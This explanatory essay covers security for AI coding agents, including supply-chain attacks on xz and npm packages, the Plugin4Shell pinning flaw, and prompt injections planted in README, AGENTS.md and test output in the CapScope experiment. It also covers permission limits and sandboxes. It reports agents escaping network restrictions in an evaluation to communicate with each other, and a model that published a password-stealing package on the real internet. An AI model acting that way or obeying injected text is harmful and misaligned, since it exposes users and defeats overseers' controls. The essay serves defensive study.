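According to Cox, Tan sent a first, harmless patch in October 2021 and then did useful work. Accounts that were probably fake complained by email that the xz project was moving too slowly and needed a new maintainer. Lasse Collin, who ran the project alone, replied that he had health problems and that it was an unpaid hobby. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly. The Intercept (2024) notes that, as a co-maintainer, Tan didn't need anyone's approval. Tan added the malicious code in February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch.

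Most of the four questions would have had reassuring answers. The account listed as the author had really written the changes, a maintainer had endorsed them, and anyone who compared hashes would have found that their copy matched Tan's release. Part of the attack was in test files that the project had always described as having no readable source, so a reviewer would have had little to read.

Asking how the software was built might have exposed a discrepancy, because Tan's release archive contained an altered build script that wasn't in the repository. An attestation would have shown that the archive didn't come from the repository alone. But Cox points out that xz's archives normally contained extra files of this kind, so a difference was not suspicious in itself. If somebody had insisted that the archive match the repository, Tan could have committed the script to the repository.

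Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks after the release because remote logins on his machine were using too much processor time. Linux distributions returned to older versions, and Collin later removed the malicious code. Requiring a second reviewer would have made the attack harder, but for most of its history xz had no second person to review changes.

If agents trust content because of its author's standing in a project, attackers have a reason to earn that standing. Few will spend two years on it, so the rule still excludes most of them. But it protects least against the attackers most determined to do damage. An agent that takes a maintainer's word would have trusted Jia Tan, who became a maintainer of XZ Utils and then put a backdoor in it.

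### Malicious packages with valid attestations

The maintainers recognised the malicious Nx packages of August 2025 because the packages lacked the project's signed build record. Less than a year later, attackers were publishing malicious packages with valid records.

On May 11, 2026, someone compromised TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of TanStack packages in six minutes. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. It also affected Grafana Labs, but the security firm Mandiant found no sign that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users.

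The attack began with an outsider's pull request. An automated job ran the outsider's code with the project's own privileges, and that code contaminated stored files that TanStack's release job later reused as its own. Once the attacker's code was running in the release job, it took the job's publishing token and used it to sign and publish the packages. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release job and its main branch. SLSA calls them indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages.

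Several news reports said the packages met SLSA Build Level 3, the highest build level. The SLSA project corrected them, explaining that npm's built-in records only reach Level 2. At that level, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record, but separate builds may still be able to influence one another. Level 3 requires that a build can't contaminate another build's stored files or access the signing secrets. The SLSA project has an interest in blaming the platform rather than the standard, but its Level 3 requirements do prohibit what the attackers did.

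A customer who checked that the packages came from the expected repository and release job would have found nothing wrong. The only visible oddity was that new packages had appeared even though both runs of the release job had failed. According to SLSA, an alert for this could have shortened the exposure by hours. TanStack has since removed the risky trigger for outsiders' pull requests and introduced stricter logins. Independent parties could also rebuild a package from the same source and compare the results, since a contaminated build would differ.

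Three weeks later a similar attack hit Red Hat. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* counted 96 malicious versions of 32 packages, all with valid npm provenance. The packages were built where they claimed to be, but Red Hat had not endorsed their code. Before allowing publication, npm checked the repository and the name of the job's file but not the branch, so the attacker could publish from temporary branches that nobody had reviewed. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) attributes the attack to a compromised GitHub account, and Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* adds that the account belonged to an employee and that the commits bypassed code review. A rule that also required evidence of review could have rejected these packages, but it would not have caught TanStack's, whose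 attestations pointed to the main branch.

Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions of another package in August, again with valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another attack in September. In October, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) described a weakness in the npm feature that lets build jobs publish without a long-lived password.

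Build attestations are still worth having. A stranger who registers a package with a name similar to a real project's can't produce an attestation from that project's repository, and the Nx attackers couldn't produce one with the token they stole. But attackers have adapted by taking over the build itself, and a harness that obeyed a package's documentation because its attestation was valid would have obeyed the attackers in all these cases.

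### Plugin4Shell and the unchecked pin

Coding agents can install plugins from online marketplaces. A careful marketplace reviews one version of a plugin and pins it by recording the identifier of the reviewed commit. The agent is supposed to install only that commit. In Plugin4Shell, the recorded identifier was correct, but the agents never compared it with the plugin's code.

*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on September 17, 2026, showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested a plugin's pinned commit without checking that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make Git supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. Trent's *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (2026) notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default,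 so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin after it was installed, without the user doing anything.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix that compares the installed version with the pin and stops if they differ. Anthropic added this check in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI added it in Codex 0.146.0. As of September 21, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google didn't plan one for Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product. Marketplaces can't fully solve the problem because the agent does the installing.

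AIR, which sells a filter for plugins, calls this the first supply-chain vulnerability for AI agents. That claim is hard to reconcile with the tampered release of Cline seven months earlier. The attacker also needs control of a plugin's repository, but that isn't hard to get if AIR is right that it found, in earlier research, 925 agent skills (packaged instructions and scripts) whose repositories others had been able to take over.

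Users who had chosen a reviewed plugin and a pinned version were as exposed as anyone else. Other plugins aren't pinned. Red Hat (2026) warns that reinstalling a Claude Code plugin can fetch whatever is on its main branch at that moment, with no fixed version or hash to check. Users may also be trusting more than they realise, because a plugin's skill can call a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server.

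### Text that agents write

Agents now write much of what other agents read, and the usual records describe this text poorly. When the agent in the web shop corrects the pricing file and commits the change, Git typically lists the developer as the author, because the harness uses the developer's settings. Some agents add a line to the commit message naming themselves as co-author, but that line doesn't show which files the agent had read or who wrote them.

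Disclosures in ordinary prose have the same limitation. SLSA's post on TanStack ends with a note that Claude helped write it. That is more than most texts disclose, but a reader still can't tell which sentences came from Claude or what it based them on.

An agent's saved notes can also fail to record where their content came from, as Monday's summary of the stranger's README did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves what the model learns about a user for later conversations. A hostile document or website could get instructions saved there that made the app send the user's later conversations to the attacker. The mistake was to treat the memory as a reliable account of the user's preferences when a third party could influence what went into it.

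GitHub's filter may do something similar. GitHub Next lists Copilot among the bots it trusts by default, so a comment by Copilot counts as approved. If Copilot summarises a report from an unknown account, other agents with the default minimum won't see the report but will see the summary, including any text copied from the report. Copilot did post the summary, but the unknown account wrote the copied text.

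An agent can even publish a package whose origin nobody could guess. Trent recounts an incident, disclosed by Anthropic in July 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 was taking part in a security evaluation and believed it was in a simulation. The fictional instructions mentioned a package that didn't exist, so the model wrote one with password-stealing code and published it on the real internet. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. Their owners couldn't have learned from an account name on the package registry that the package came from a test.

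The harness can preserve this information because every text the model reads passes through it. For each change, it could save the model's name, the user's request and a list of everything in the context, with each item's author where known. Agents read fairly few files per task, so the list would usually be short. If a reviewer saw that the agent had read an unknown package's changelog before changing the payment code, they would know to check that change more closely.

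The harness would have to write the list, outside the model's control. If the model wrote it, a hostile text could cause the model to leave that text out. SLSA Level 3 has the same requirement for build services, where the build can't write or sign its own record. The list would also have to be stored in the repository or a service the team shares, since labels on one developer's disk aren't available to anyone else.

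### What provenance rules cost

Filtering content by its author mostly disadvantages newcomers. Under GitHub's default for public repositories, an agent doesn't see a bug report from someone who has never contributed, however good it is, until a maintainer endorses it. Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks in 142.7 million items. Even if outsiders had written only a tenth of those items, removing everything they wrote would hide about 330,000 harmless items for each attack. Removing only the hidden text in outsiders' posts, as Nakibly and Babo recommend, would lose far less harmless content, but it lets through attacks written in visible text.

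The trade-off is worst for agents that sort new issues. They mostly read reports from strangers, so GitHub suggests a lower minimum for them. In the census, they were also the most common target among projects' own agents. An agent that reviews code can manage with merged content alone, so the filter protects it while removing little that it needs.

Missing records are a more common problem. A test the developer wrote this morning has no commit yet, a ZIP archive may come without its history, and command output never had any. A harness that rejects everything without a record will reject the developer's own work, but if it accepts such files, attackers can get around the check by stripping the record, for instance by sending an archive instead of a link to a repository. A file's location can still be evidence of who wrote it when few people can write to the folder, as with managed settings,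 but an unrecorded file in a cloned workspace could have come from anyone.

Endorsement also takes work, often from people who have no time for it. GitHub Next considers it impractical for maintainers to vet everything an agent sees, and Collin's emails show what can happen when a tired volunteer accepts help. Vetting packages is even harder. If the web shop has 800 packages and a teammate spends ten minutes on each, the review takes 133 hours. Ten minutes is far too little to read a package properly, and some packages will need another review after the next update.

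The obvious answer is to share the work. SLSA describes signed summaries, in which one trusted organisation checks a package's attestations and publishes the result, so that everyone else needs to verify only one signature. That would make it practical for a harness to look up all 800 packages in the web shop. The team would then be relying on that organisation's judgment about how closely to read the code, and there may be no one willing to read the code of small packages that few people use.

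## Limiting what the agent may do, whatever it reads

If nothing in the 800 packages could give the agent new permissions, it would matter less that nobody has read them all. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends building agents this way and treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A user or administrator sets the limits, ordinary software enforces them, and no file, web page or tool output can extend them. If the model proposes a forbidden action and the harness blocks it, that doesn't count as a security failure, whether a stranger's text or the model's own mistake led to the proposal.

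### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to files in its own folder so that it could record statistics there. The billing records were in the same folder. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

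The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did. It held some permissions from Tymshare and some from the customer, and it couldn't specify which to use when it opened a file. Hardy explains why the obvious repairs didn't work. The compiler could have rejected the billing file's name, but the folder had other sensitive files, and some people had good reasons to send output there. Tymshare then let programs choose between two sets of permissions, but some programs soon needed more than two.

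Coding agents have the same problem, though *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences from the older cases. First, a model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on how a request is worded. Second, permissions pass through a longer chain of people, programs and other agents. Third, the attacker's request comes inside a document or a tool's output, whereas Tymshare's customer had to enter it as a command.

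### Names and capabilities

Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" proving that its holder may access a certain object. Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have supplied another for the debugging output. Each capability both identifies a file and permits the compiler to write to it. The customer wouldn't have had a capability for the billing file, so couldn't have given one to the compiler.

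Most operating systems instead attach permissions to names. A program asks for a file by name, and the system checks whether the user's account may open it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, point out that one party can then supply the name while another supplies the permission, as happened at Tymshare. They call it ambient authority when a program can't choose which of its permissions it is using. (Here "authority" means access to a resource, not the standing to give instructions.)

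Capabilities also make it easier to apply the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder add that a program should have no access by default. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes both principles and observes that coding agents routinely violate them. Once installed, the agents can use the user's files, passwords and network connection, and they then read text written by strangers.

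### How CapScope fixes permissions in advance

Bouras and colleagues built CapScope to apply least privilege to coding agents. It works with an agent that divides its task among sub-agents, which are separate model sessions that each do part of the work:

1. Before the agent opens any file, a separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files and folders, but not their contents. The model predicts which files and commands the task will need.
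2. The harness checks this prediction, converts it into a list of permissions and freezes the list as the maximum for the session. It keeps the list outside the model's context, so nothing the model reads later can add to it.
3. When the main agent creates a sub-agent, it requests permissions for that part of the work. The harness grants only those within the maximum.
4. Before every tool call, the harness checks the permissions of the particular agent that made it. If none of them covers the call, the harness blocks it and tells the model.

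Each permission is a pair Cap[e, φ]. The effect e is reading, writing or executing, and φ is a test of the call's arguments, such as whether a path is inside a certain folder or a command starts with certain words. A sub-agent may receive Cap[e, φ′] only if the maximum contains some Cap[e, φ] for which

φ′(a) ⇒ φ(a) for all arguments a

so every call the sub-agent may make is one that the maximum already allowed. A sub-agent can receive permission to write one file if the task has permission to write to the whole folder, but not the reverse.

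Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that these are not quite capabilities in Hardy's sense. The model still requests files by name, and the harness checks whether that agent may have them. This improves on ambient authority because the harness checks a short list made for one agent and one task, instead of allowing whatever the user's account allows.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix failing login tests, and the test output contains hostile text telling the agent to replace a security key in the source code. A general list of forbidden files probably wouldn't include the file that holds the key, since it's an ordinary source file. Under CapScope, the sub-agent that runs the tests reads the hostile text but isn't allowed to edit anything, and only a sub-agent that doesn't run the tests may edit the source code.

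### The 300 runs

Bouras and colleagues compared four ways of granting permissions, with the same division into sub-agents each time. They planted an instruction in a README, an AGENTS.md, a skill file, a source comment or the test output. It requested something plausible but unnecessary, such as running one of the project's own utilities. Five repair tasks, five places for the instruction and three trials of each combination gave 75 runs for each arrangement:

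| How the harness grants permissions | Injected action executed | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| Permissions chosen for the task and shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference because it covered actions like deleting everything or reading password files, which the planted instructions didn't ask for. Under CapScope, the model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness blocked it in all but three. In those three, the instruction was in AGENTS.md, which the main agent reads before it hands out work. Bouras and colleagues explain that hostile text can influence how the main agent describes a subtask,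 and so which permissions the sub-agent gets, though never beyond the maximum.

Most of the improvement came from giving each sub-agent its own permissions. The agent in the web shop works alone, so it would need permission to run the tests and to edit the pricing file, and would have both permissions when it read a hostile test output. Its protection would presumably be closer to the 33 of 75 for shared permissions than to the 3 of 75.

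CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two, the prediction had left out a permission that the repair needed. In two others, the sub-agent running the tests suggested the right edit, but the main agent never passed it to a sub-agent that could make it. The other three passed their tests but ran out of time, partly because models kept retrying a blocked action. A user watching the session could have stopped the retries.

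The experiment used only five short Python projects, with one bug each, and one model, qwen3.5-flash. Predicting which files a one-line repair needs is much easier than predicting what an agent will need to move a large project to a new framework. Bouras and colleagues also left out attacks through file names. Strangers chose many of the file names in a cloned repository, so even CapScope's first step may read a little text written by strangers.

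### When an approved name leads elsewhere

A limit expressed in names works only if each name refers to the thing the limit was meant to cover. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, traces many published attacks on coding agents to mismatches between names and what they refer to. A harmless-looking file name can be a link to a private file, and an approved program can do something quite different when run with an unusual option. CapScope's file tools handle links by working out where a path leads, but the same problem exists for programs, settings and the user's own approvals.

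Commey's system works out which file, program or server a request would affect, and checks whether the agent is allowed to affect it. He tested it with 74 attacks, assuming an adversary who already had complete control of the agent. A list of allowed tools stopped only 8 of them, and adding a typical command sandbox raised that to 18. His own system let 2 succeed and held 14 for a person to review. The extra security also prevented some legitimate work, as the system completed 43 of 46 harmless operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. Commey wrote both the attacks and the defence, and found eight flaws in his system while doing so.

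### The Rule of Two

Meta's Rule of Two limits combinations of powers instead of individual actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions, because the worst attacks need all three too. Hostile text has to reach the agent, the agent has to have access to something valuable, and it has to be able to send something out or do damage.

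An agent that reads strangers' files (A), can use the developer's access keys (B) and can push code (C) has all three properties. The developer could remove A with an author-lineage filter, but the filter would block packages that the web shop needs. Removing B is easier if the developer only has to run the agent where there are no keys. But if a company keeps its source code secret, the workspace is itself private data, so removing the keys doesn't remove B. Removing C completely would make the task impossible, because correcting the pricing file changes state.

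Meta's examples are less strict than the wording of its rule. It counts a travel assistant as lacking C even though the assistant makes bookings, because a person confirms each one. Similarly, a coding agent could edit a copy of the project with no network access, and a developer could review the changes before they left the copy. Meta also allows an agent's powers to change partway through. The agent could look up documentation online while it had no private data, then permanently lose network access before it opened the customer database.

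The rule still requires someone to judge which inputs are untrustworthy. A harness designer who trusts local files would conclude that the web shop's agent lacks A and could safely have both B and C, which is wrong if the rounding package is hostile. It's safer to assume that a coding agent always has A, since this is nearly always correct and removes the need to judge each file.

GitHub's *Under the hood*, published in March 2026, describes automated agents designed on a similar assumption, that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. The agent runs in a container without passwords or keys, and separate programs add the keys to its requests after they leave the container. The agent can read from GitHub while it works, but its changes wait in a queue until it has finished. Other programs then check the changes against limits set for the job, such as a maximum of three pull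 requests, and remove any secrets they find. This is close to removing B and supervising C, though software does the supervising.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox restricts what a running program can reach, whatever its code tries to do. The operating system enforces the limits, so they also apply to any programs that the first one starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes this as a feature of Claude Code's sandbox, which limits both file access and network connections. Without the file limit, a hostile program could rewrite files that later run with fewer restrictions, and without the network limit, it could send away everything it was allowed to read.

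Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Anthropic says it covers shell commands but not the agent's own file tools, MCP servers or hooks. Anthropic also says that if the sandbox can't start, commands run without it unless the user has changed that setting. A project's settings can't turn off the file restrictions. Codex's sandbox is on by default and lets the agent write to the workspace, except for the Git folder and Codex settings, which are read-only. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI makes secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts.

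OpenAI also warns that a container is not enough if someone turns off the sandbox inside it. A malicious project could then send out anything in the container, including the user's Codex login. OpenAI therefore recommends this arrangement only for trusted repositories, which means the user must again judge who wrote the code.

A network exception can also allow more than the developer intended. A coding agent often needs to download packages, so a sandbox may permit connections to a package service and block everything else. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which agents in an evaluation used such a service to get around their network restrictions and communicate with one another. The paper attributes this to limits that did not cover what the service could do on the agents' behalf. That diagnosis is fair, but it shows how much developers have to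 get right in the harness before they can stop worrying about what the agent reads.

### Choosing the limits

Somebody also has to decide which permissions a task needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions once. A coding agent receives a new task in ordinary language each time and often discovers what the task involves only halfway through. CapScope uses a model to predict the permissions, but nobody can prove that the prediction matches what the user wanted.

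*Aletheia* (2026) describes a system that tests whether a task needs the permissions an instruction file requests. The system removes one permission and runs the task again. If the result still passes its tests, the task didn't need that permission, and the system flags the file as suspicious. This could catch an AGENTS.md that asks for access to passwords to fix a discount. The method only works for tasks with good tests, and it may flag an honest file that lists permissions other tasks need.

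When a prediction is too narrow, CapScope can ask the user to approve one more permission, though Bouras and colleagues turned this off for their experiment. A user who is asked has to work out whether the step is reasonable and who suggested it, which is the kind of judgment the limits were supposed to replace. People who approve nearly every prompt probably won't do that.

### Misusing permissions the task needs

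An attacker who can't get the agent any new permissions can still try to misuse the ones it has. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that capabilities can't prevent every confused-deputy attack. Capabilities stop an attacker from naming a file that only the deputy may change. But if the deputy already has capabilities for two files, and the attacker's input influences which one it writes to, the attacker can affect a protected file without naming it. Rajani and colleagues also proved that tracking where the influence came from, as taint tracking does, can prevent such attacks. Limits on permissions therefore work better with this kind of information-flow control than as a replacement for it.

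Permitted channels for sending data have a similar weakness. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent may send data somewhere and outsiders can see what arrives, no system can prevent leaks by checking permissions alone. The system must also check the content or amount of data. Suppose an agent that reviews code knows about an unpublished security flaw and may post public comments. A stranger's text could lead the agent to describe the flaw in a comment, and the permission check would pass. Both attacks that got through Commey's system worked this way, hiding a secret in traffic to a server the agent was allowed to contact.

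The web shop also has to let the agent run its tests. A rule that allows the test command doesn't limit what the project's own code does once the tests start, so Bouras and colleagues say that a sandbox is still necessary. A sandbox with no network access would stop the kind of attack that Zhu and colleagues planted, which tried to send a secret to a server. The test code might still change other files in the workspace, including some that a program outside the sandbox will run later. According to Commey, most of the escapes in one published series of seven worked this way, without breaking the sandbox itself. The code could also falsely print that every test had passed, and the agent might accept the result.

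Permission to edit source code is the hardest to limit. An agent that may correct the discount in the pricing file can also write something there that gives an attacker free orders. Both are permitted edits to the same file, so checking which files the agent edits and which commands it runs can't distinguish them. Meta writes that an injection has no meaningful impact on an email agent in a test environment without sensitive data. A coding agent in the same environment can still do harm, because the file it edits will eventually run on the shop's server, with access to orders and payments that the agent never had.

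### Checking the result instead of every source

Suppose the web shop's developer runs the agent in a sandbox with no keys, lets it edit only a copy of the project, and blocks network access after npm has installed the packages. A hostile rounding package could still waste the agent's time, damage files that Git can restore, or mislead the agent about the cause of the bug. The developer can tolerate these harms without knowing anything about the publisher. As long as the sandbox works, good limits largely remove the need to judge each text in advance to prevent theft or damage outside the project.

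Even with limits on what the agent may do, the developer still has to judge its answer and its edits, because people will act on the answer and the edits will run outside the sandbox. But the developer can do this after the agent has finished, and for a small task it is far easier than judging everything the agent read. Hostile text could be in any of 800 packages, but the developer only has to check a one-line correction, and anyone who knows the shop's discount rule can tell whether "at least" is right.

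If the agent returns three thousand changed lines, nobody will read them all with equal care. A record of what the agent had read would help the reviewer decide where to look first.
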